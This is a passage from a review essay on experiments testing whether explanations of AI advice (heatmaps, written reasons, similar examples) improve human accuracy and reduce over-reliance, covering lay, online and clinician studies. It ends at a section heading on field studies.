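| Prediction-only advice, low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.6 |
| Prediction-only advice, high risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 3.2 |

People with explained advice do clearly better than people with no advice, but most of the gain seems to come from the prediction itself. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a random person with explained advice is more accurate than a random person with no advice 64% of the time, and more accurate than a random person with only the prediction 53% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

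The conversion to percentage points is rough because the standard deviation depends on how many cases each person judges. If equally skilled people each judged 16 cases, luck alone would give their accuracy a standard deviation of about 12 points. With 64 cases it would be about 6 points, so a one-point gain would be 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.09.

Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in an experiment have distorted its result. Researchers may not report how they assigned people to groups, for instance, or may drop many participants from the analysis. Haag rated the risk as low in 17 experiments and high in four, and had some concerns about the other 12. The four high-risk experiments reported the largest gains over prediction-only advice. Without them, the average gain is 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is not statistically significant.

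Explanations may still add a small benefit, since the interval for the low-risk experiments includes a gain of about 1.6 correct decisions per 100. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably, and most have far fewer. A single experiment that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a small benefit.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average gain over prediction-only advice was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the experiments used post-hoc explanations, so Haag could not test whether transparent models do better. Few experiments reported how faithful their explanations were, so Haag also could not test whether faithful explanations help more.

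### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. According to the summary by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, the pairs did worse on average than the better partner across 74 studies. The pairs tended to beat both partners when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when it was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence figures led to complementary performance, meaning better results than either partner achieved alone.

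Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had too little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback. The researchers therefore reanalysed the data, separating the studies that gave feedback from those that did not.

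In studies with explanations but no feedback, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.48). In studies with both explanations and feedback, pairs did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. People may need feedback to learn how to judge the AI's advice from its explanations. For example, someone who finds out that the AI was wrong each time its heatmap highlighted the edge of an image can start to reject advice that comes with such a heatmap.

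The evidence is tentative because no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the pattern persisted when the researchers accounted for several known differences. Only 24 results cover explanations combined with feedback, compared with 148 for explanations alone. The loss of 0.31 measures how far performance fell short of the better partner's, so it does not show that explanations did harm. The same people might have done even worse with prediction-only advice.

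### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that explanations did not improve participants' accuracy, even though participants received feedback after every decision. They asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o made the predictions. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw reasons in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

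Participants followed the advice significantly more often when the prediction came with neutral reasons than when it came alone. Extremely persuasive reasons had no clear effect, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra agreement came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with neutral reasons, compared with 23% for the two persuasive versions, though this difference could be due to chance.

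This result makes it less likely that feedback is enough to make explanations useful, but does not rule it out. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, and with 80 people per format the experiment would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment does show that longer or more forceful reasons are not an obvious remedy.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The AI gave its prediction and confidence, and some participants also saw explanations, such as highlighted words. If an AI is usually right, such indiscriminate agreement can raise accuracy, as the formula for joint accuracy shows, even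 though people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Readable models can have the same problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The predictions were identical for all participants, but only some could see the model's formula. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but those who could see the formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, for example on apartments with an unusual combination of rooms.

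The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. Mishra and colleagues think people attended to the model's reasoning instead of the case. Under either explanation, being able to follow the calculation did not lead people to ask whether it suited the particular apartment. A doctor could likewise check every addition in a risk score and still miss that the patient has a condition the score does not include.

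### Making people think, and what it costs

Making people think about a case before they can accept the advice can reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that do this, which they call cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think*. A program can ask for the person's own decision first, delay the advice, or show it only on request. Participants in their experiment had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least.

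The extra effort is a practical obstacle. If a program delayed its advice by 30 seconds on each of 100 scans, it would add 50 minutes to a doctor's work. If the AI were right 80% of the time, 40 of those minutes would go to scans it got right.

People may have good reason to accept advice without checking it. A check is worthwhile if

q × s × V > c,

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, s the chance that checking reveals and corrects the error, V the value of correcting it, and c the cost of the check. Suppose a participant earns 10 cents for a correct answer and can correct half of the AI's errors by checking. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth one cent on average. If it is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth a quarter of a cent, so people have less reason to look for errors as the AI improves.

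Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with mazes. The AI named an exit, and an explanation could highlight the route to it. Compared with prediction-only advice, explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where finding the route alone took a lot of effort, but not in easy mazes, where people could check the answer with little effort even without an explanation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, draw the related conclusion that people rely on AI less blindly when a correct answer is worth the effort.

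### Can the user check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations lead to complementary performance only when they let people verify the AI's answer. To catch errors, people need information that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, and a description of the model's reasoning often doesn't provide it. If a loan model lists income and age as its main reasons, the list may look much the same whether or not the borrower goes on to repay. A highlighted route through a maze does let people verify the answer, because they can see whether it runs into a wall.

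This argument could explain why Marusich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. A participant can confirm that a student studies five hours a week, but can't tell by reading whether that student passed. The argument also fits an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in which people judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a threshold. According to Haag, people detected more of the AI's errors when they also saw example meals, which they could compare with the new one.

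The most direct comparison of tasks comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Their participants answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test (LSAT) or solved visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing picture in a pattern. For both tasks, the researchers chose items so that the AI was right 60% of the time. There were 20 people in each group, and each person answered ten questions. An error counts as corrected only if the person rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one:

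| Task and support | Right advice followed | AI errors corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, reasons written by an AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Puzzles, reasons written by an AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

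On LSAT questions, people who saw the AI's written reasons scored 24 percentage points higher than people who saw only its predictions. About 16 of those points came from following correct advice more often and 8 from correcting the AI's errors more often. This is one of the few results in which explanations seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. Readers can check an argument about a short passage against the passage itself, which is the kind of checking Fok and Weld mean.

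On the puzzles, no kind of support did significantly better than prediction-only advice. AI-written reasons had the lowest rate of corrected errors, though the difference between the groups was not quite significant. In a separate experiment, 27 people solved puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

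These results don't fit the verification argument well, because people can in principle check a puzzle answer too, by testing whether the proposed rule holds in every row. Participants without AI support solved only 25% of the puzzles, so many may have lacked the skill to check. The expert-written LSAT reasons should also have been easy to check against the passage, yet they helped much less than the AI-written ones. People may have found the expert-written reasons harder to verify in practice, but if we call an explanation verifiable only after it has helped, no result could count against the argument. A fair test would first measure how quickly and accurately people can check each explanation, and then examine whether this predicts their decisions.

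The large LSAT gain that Cohen and colleagues reported also needs replication. The groups were small, and nobody answered the questions without AI support, so the study cannot show that the pairs beat people working alone. The paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, which suggests a copying mistake. In the puzzle study, different AI models advised different groups, so the groups differed in more than the kind of support.

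### When data sources agree

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and laboratory values. It might help people to see what the system concludes from each source separately, since a conflict could warn them of an error. Mishra and colleagues tested this with their used-car listings. GPT-5.1 judged whether each asking price was reasonable, once from the photographs, once from the technical specifications and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and some also saw the two separate ones, written reasons, or both:

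| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict with reasons | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with reasons | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Participants' accuracy rises down the table, but they reject wrong advice less often. When shown everything, they decided better mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and they would have done even better by always agreeing. Written reasons raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points, which was significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test but would be borderline in a conventional two-sided test. Separate verdicts raised it by an average of 2.2 points, which was not significant.

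When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants therefore treated agreement as evidence that the advice was right, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted.

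In a real system, conflict between sources may well predict errors, and people might learn to use it if they received feedback, which these participants did not. But the experiment gives reason for caution about showing doctors how far the networks in an ensemble agree. Networks trained on the same records can share a mistake, and seeing them agree could make doctors less likely to catch it. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about reliability.

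### People who prefer not to know

Most experiments show everyone the explanation, whereas real software often requires users to click a button to see it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people choose to see the explanation. Rand (2026) describes the set-up in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. Chan recruited 2,512 people online to review pairs of requests for $10,000 loans. The AI rated one borrower's risk of default as below 10% and the other's as above 90%. Participants could follow the advice and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. They could also ask for an explanation of the ratings.

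The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for being non-White or female. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the advice, even though following it maximised profit. Chan gave some participants a fixed bonus and others a bonus that depended on repayment. The second group wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that the difference in avoidance between the two groups was 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. These figures imply that about 45% of participants with a fixed bonus avoided the explanation.

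Chan concludes that people with a repayment bonus avoided knowledge that would have made a profitable decision uncomfortable. The difference faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and sex. These changes should have mattered little if people had skipped the explanations simply because they needed only the prediction and wanted to save time.

In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when the explanations told them something new and helped them predict more accurately. They seem to have had trouble imagining in advance how they would use the information. Staff may therefore rarely open optional explanations, especially if their organisation rewards them for results that an explanation could call into question, so low use would not show that the explanations were useless.

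### What online tasks cannot show

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. The participants in 20 of them were lay people or online workers, and in about a third the researchers simulated the AI instead of using a real one. This makes it hard to apply the results to trained professionals. A lay person may be unable to tell that a heatmap for pneumonia highlights the wrong part of the chest, whereas a radiologist might see it at once, although one who has used the system for months may have stopped checking the heatmaps.

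The stakes are also usually low. Chan's study is an exception. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), its registration, states that the decisions affected real loans. A person who could harm a patient has more reason to check advice than one who could lose ten cents, but has less time to do so when other patients are waiting, so it is unclear whether over-reliance in a hospital would be lower or higher than in these experiments.

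Researchers also make AI errors unusually common so they can study them. The AI was wrong in 25% of Mishra and colleagues' cases and 40% of Cohen and colleagues'. If it were wrong in 5%, a participant who judged 30 cases would see only one or two errors, too few to measure how well that person catches them. We therefore learn little from these experiments about whether people stay alert when errors are rare.

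The way researchers measure reliance can change it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their own decision before they saw the advice. This order lets researchers see who changes a right answer to a wrong one, but it is also a cognitive forcing design that reduces over-reliance. People who see a recommendation as soon as they open a patient's record may follow more wrong advice than these participants did.

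## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

Professionals may be able to use explanations that lay people cannot judge. If an AI diagnoses Lyme disease because a rash is ring-shaped, a doctor knows which other diseases cause such rashes and can look for their signs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether such knowledge protects people from wrong advice. They gave the same kinds of AI support to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, and the preprint gives the detailed figures.

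### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant judged 12 photographs from a pool in which half showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and half showed harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some groups also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs or written reasons. People were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with the AI. The table shows how much each kind of support changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

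| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful. The gap between the two effects was 34.5 points with written reasons and 23.2 points with the prediction alone, a significant difference (p = 0.032). The extra benefit and the extra harm could each be due to chance, as could the overall advantage of 2.9 points. The experiment is good evidence that written reasons made people follow the advice more, but weaker evidence for the size of either effect. Xu gives the same two changes for written reasons, rounded to 13% and 21%, in *The Persuasively Misinformed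 Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the published version.

The reasons came from GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, not from the model that made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that their instructions may have made the text sound confident. In one case the diagnostic model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." The texts rarely described signs of disease that were absent, but they often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person who found the mole slightly uneven could take this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

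The similar photographs were also unlikely to warn people of an error, because the program picked only photographs with the diagnosis the AI had predicted. If it had included the closest photographs with the other diagnosis, people could have noticed that the mole resembled those more.

Written reasons persuaded lay people even when the reasons were poor. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people shown written reasons gained about 9 points more than those shown similar photographs and about 12 points more than those shown heatmaps.

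Nearly all of the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms, as people recognised harmless moles 11.1 points more often with the AI. They recognised melanomas 0.5 points more often, which is not a significant gain.

### Physicians diagnosing skin diseases

The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three diagnoses for each, with the most likely one first. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. Without the AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and had it somewhere on their list in 16.1%. With the AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The second gain is about twice the first, so they probably often added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first.

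Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise, but the physicians' accuracy was also too low to fall much. The AI gave wrong predictions for an average of 2.5 photographs per physician. If a physician working alone would have got 11.5% of those right, wrong advice could reduce the number of correct answers by only about 0.3. For a lay person, with two wrong predictions and an accuracy of 69.7%, it could reduce the number by about 1.4.

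Accuracy also does not capture one kind of over-reliance. Suppose a patient has skin lymphoma, the physician's first guess is psoriasis, and the AI suggests eczema. If the physician switches to eczema, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy is unchanged because her first guess was wrong too.

Comparing physicians with medical students is a fairer test of expertise, because 320 students did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues call people deferential if they were right only on photographs where the AI was also right. The share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. This supports the idea that expertise protects people from deferring to the AI, but the measure partly reflects diagnostic skill. For example, a physician might ignore the AI and be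 right 11.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, she has a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both, so she will usually count as deferential even though she ignored the AI.

The same problem affects a finding in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The most deferential participants had the lowest accuracy without AI. This may mean that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead, but people who cannot make the diagnosis themselves tend to end up in the deferential group whether or not they trust the AI.

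Adding written reasons to the prediction did not measurably improve the physicians' accuracy. Physicians ranked the right diagnosis first 25.8 percentage points more often with the prediction alone, 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with written reasons. On average they did best with only the prediction, as Zewe writes, but the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, so the comparison is imprecise. The 95% interval for written reasons compared with the prediction alone runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

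Written reasons may have helped physicians to judge their own ability. Without AI, the more confident physicians were hardly more accurate than the others (a correlation of 0.08). With written reasons, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement remained when the AI was wrong. However, these correlations appear to compare physicians with one another. They do not show that each physician knew which of her own diagnoses were doubtful, which she would need to know to decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist.

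The AI in this part of the study was also more accurate than it would have been in practice, because the researchers chose photographs so that it would be right about 79% of the time. On the full set of test images, its average accuracy for the four main diseases was only 48%. For the moles, participants saw an accuracy close to the model's real 85%. AI accuracy also matters for fairness. In Xu and colleagues' study, AI support seemed to narrow the difference in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin from 4.6 to 2.9 points. They cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which the difference also shrank when the AI was 84% accurate but grew when it was 47% accurate.

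### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some made their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. Others saw the AI's diagnosis together with the photograph, made their own, and reconsidered it after the program hid the AI's. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians, and either difference could be due to chance.

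More people were deferential when the AI came first. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among lay people and was largest, at 19.0 points, among physicians with written reasons. In a group of average size, 19 points is about four physicians. Neither increase was significant after the researchers accounted for differences between participants.

In the preprint's abstract, the researchers wrote that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. They weakened this claim in the published abstract, reproduced by Stanford University, writing that showing the suggestion first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. Columbia DBMI nevertheless describes clinicians who saw the suggestion first as "noticeably more likely to defer to it".

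Other evidence, however, favours giving advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came afterwards. The two concerns are compatible, because early advice can stop a doctor from settling on a wrong idea or from having a right one. Which effect is larger should depend on how often the AI is right when the doctor would have been wrong, and how often it is wrong when she would have been right.

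Asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the advice therefore may not lead to better decisions. But it gives the hospital a record of how often the advice changes a right diagnosis into a wrong one, which would otherwise be hard to measure.

### Heatmaps as a safeguard against a biased model

Explanations might be most valuable when a model has learned something wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). Without AI, their accuracy was about 73%.

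The AI rated how likely each disease was. The researchers randomly assigned half of the clinicians to see a heatmap as well, which isolates the heatmap's effect. With a reasonably accurate model, the prediction alone raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the prediction with a heatmap raised it by 4.4. The heatmap therefore added 1.5 points, or three more correct judgments in 200.

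The clinicians also saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them regain it.

This test favoured heatmaps in one respect, because the biased model's heatmaps looked different from a sound model's. Any clinician can see a bright collarbone, but she also has to conclude that the model ignored the lungs and that she should disregard its probability. Jabbour similarly says that a clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Clinicians who have often seen heatmaps spill over into irrelevant parts of an image might also dismiss a bright collarbone as another case of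 spillover.

The result is a problem for any safety plan that relies on clinicians to notice bad reasoning. An engineer who compared the heatmaps of a hundred elderly patients might spot the pattern, but a clinician sees and decides about one patient at a time.

### Short answers, lists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues tested three formats for explaining a language model's diagnosis on 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read 20 short case descriptions with CT or MRI scans from the image quizzes of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and typed a diagnosis for each. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which gave either a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

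The different instructions also changed how often GPT-4 was right. In the table, the figures for the list refer to the first diagnosis on it. The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues report separate figures for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases in which it was not:

| Format | GPT-4 right | Gain over no AI (points) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
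| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists with step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those with short answers (0.3 to 14.2). Much of this gain may come from better predictions, because GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it gave a short answer. That difference of one case could add up to five points to the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice. The short answers also included some reasons. In the published example, the short answer links a mass in the eye to signs of cancer elsewhere in the body.

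Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality. When they accounted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasons still did better than short answers. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant effect. In those cases, radiologists were right 89.6% of the time with short answers, 95.8% with lists and 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, compared with 77.6% without AI. The researchers object that this second analysis drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference. This is reasonable, but format and quality changed together in the dropped cases, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

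The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. This may be true in comparison with lists, since radiologists followed wrong advice far less often when given step-by-step reasons. But radiologists given short answers rejected wrong advice just as often as those given step-by-step reasons. The apparent benefit of step-by-step reasons over short answers is that radiologists followed correct advice more often and received more of it.

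The lists did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop searching for a sixth diagnosis because a list of five looks complete. They also report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so none of the formats led to complementary performance.

### What professionals prefer

Professionals' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser and colleagues (2024) had 85 healthcare practitioners interpret chest X-rays with advice from an AI. The AI explained its advice with text, heatmaps or both. Text, the kind of explanation the practitioners preferred, led them to rely on the AI too much. Adding a heatmap to the text reduced the over-reliance, perhaps because it showed them where on the X-ray to check the text.

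In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) gave dermatologists explanations similar to those that dermatologists give. Compared with AI advice without explanations, these significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. According to Xu and colleagues, the experiment found no significant difference in accuracy. Whether more trust is useful or harmful depends on whether doctors had been ignoring good advice or had been right to be cautious.

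In the other experiments, clinicians' ratings and confidence also did not match the differences in their accuracy. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment rated all three formats as about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. The physicians in the dermatology study became significantly more confident with written reasons and heatmaps, but not with the prediction alone, which produced the largest average gain in accuracy. A hospital that chooses software by asking its doctors which explanations they like could therefore choose the explanations that mislead them most.

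### Favourable results

Other experiments with professionals did find that explanations improved performance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later study by Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions both with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless lesions, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

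This comparison does isolate the effect of the explanations, because the dermatologists had the AI's prediction both times. But they all took part in both phases, so if the explanations came second, practice may account for some of the 2.8-point gain. Although the average rose, 20 people did worse. If explanations consistently distract some dermatologists, a hospital might do better to let people switch them off, but one experiment isn't enough to tell who is consistently distracted and who did worse by chance.

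The strongest favourable result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers in an electronics factory checked products for defects, making 9,600 assessments, and radiologists checked chest X-rays for lung lesions, making 5,650. Everyone saw the AI's predictions, but only some saw heatmaps explaining them, so this design also isolates the effect of the explanation. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

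Two other well-known successes do not isolate the effect of explanations. In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) used boosted trees to warn anaesthetists that a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall. The system was trained on the records of more than 50,000 operations and displayed the factors behind each warning as SHAP values. Anaesthetists predicted low oxygen better with the system than without it. The researchers estimated that if anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of such episodes, they could anticipate 30% with the system. Since the study compared the system with no AI, the warnings might have achieved the same improvement without the explanations.

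The SHAP values might still help anaesthetists decide what to change during an operation when they expect oxygen to fall, because a list of contributing factors could suggest where to look first. This comparison did not measure that use. To test it, researchers would have to compare the actions that anaesthetists choose with and without the list. They would also have to check whether those actions help, because a factor that raises the predicted risk may not cause the fall in oxygen.

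Barnett and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype network that sorts EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into six patterns, some of which can harm the brain. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without the network's help, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. This is a large gain from a partly transparent model, but the professionals saw the network's predictions and examples together. A third condition with only the predictions would have shown what the examples contributed.

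A 2026 trial with 72 physicians tested a rating averaged over three language models. Physicians who saw the rating scored 7.6 points higher, but they also received a second cue, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the rating. Averaging also hides any disagreement between the models.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between the experiments comes from differences in what they compare. The EEG and surgery experiments measured the gain from a prediction and an explanation together, so the explanations may have added nothing. Results still vary among the experiments that isolated the effect of the explanation, from no measurable benefit for physicians diagnosing skin disease to a gain of 7.7 points for factory workers.

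The AI's error rate could account for part of the remaining conflict. If an explanation changes accuracy by R points when the AI is right and by W points when it is wrong, its overall effect is

p × R + (1 − p) × W,

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right. For lay people judging moles, written reasons added 4.8 points to the effect of right advice and subtracted 6.5 from the effect of wrong advice. If people responded in the same way to AIs of any accuracy, the overall changes in accuracy, in percentage points, would be:

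| AI right | Prediction alone, compared with no AI | Written reasons, compared with no AI | What the reasons add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 | −0.9 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| 83% | +4.7 | +7.7 | +2.9 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 | +4.2 |

The same explanation would look harmful in an experiment with a poor AI and helpful in one with a good AI, although in every row it makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. It starts to help when the AI's accuracy exceeds about 58%. Researchers who raise the AI's error rate to study over-reliance will therefore tend to get worse results for explanations than a hospital with an accurate model would.

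Whether clinicians notice a model's errors also depends on the kind of error. An ordinary model makes many kinds of mistakes, and a clinician will recognise some of them. The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment made the same mistake for a whole group of patients, and the mistake was plausible because pneumonia is common in old age. A model's overall accuracy could be high even if nearly all of its errors involved patients over 80.

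Tasks also differ in how easily a professional can check the explanation. A heatmap on a circuit board or lung scan marks a possible defect or lesion. Finding the place is a large part of the work, and an inspector who looks there can often see whether something is wrong, much as people could check the highlighted route through a maze at a glance. Heatmaps are harder to check in cases of respiratory failure. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lungs, so a heatmap that marks the cloudy area does not show which disease caused it. Written reasons for a skin diagnosis are often just as hard to check, because whether a border counts as irregular is partly a matter of judgment, and the text influences that judgment.

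Finally, the professionals differed in how expert they were at the task. The factory workers were inspecting electronic products and the dermatologists were diagnosing skin lesions, which is their specialty, but the primary care physicians got 11.5% of their diagnoses right without help. A physician who cannot recognise pityriasis rosea has little to compare the AI's reasons with, so she may gain most from simply seeing a diagnosis she had not considered. This would fit the results, but the experiments also differ in task, explanation and AI accuracy, so they can't show which difference matters most.

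Apart from the factory workers, all the professionals in these experiments worked in medicine, and nearly all judged a fixed image or recording. Pilots, drivers and operators of chemical plants watch a situation that keeps changing, and may have seconds to respond. Xu and colleagues kept participants who averaged up to five minutes per photograph. The anaesthetists' task is closer to control-room work, because oxygen levels change from minute to minute, but their experiment did not test explanations on their own. A heatmap that helps an inspector who has time to study it could distract an operator who has to act before reading the whole display.

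## Field studies, deployed systems and documented cases

Most of the professionals in the experiments judged old cases, where a wrong answer harmed nobody. Field studies follow people through their real work. Two of them varied how much of the reasoning behind an algorithm's advice staff could see, but neither concerns safety, as one took place at a competition for social projects and the other at a fashion company.

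### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

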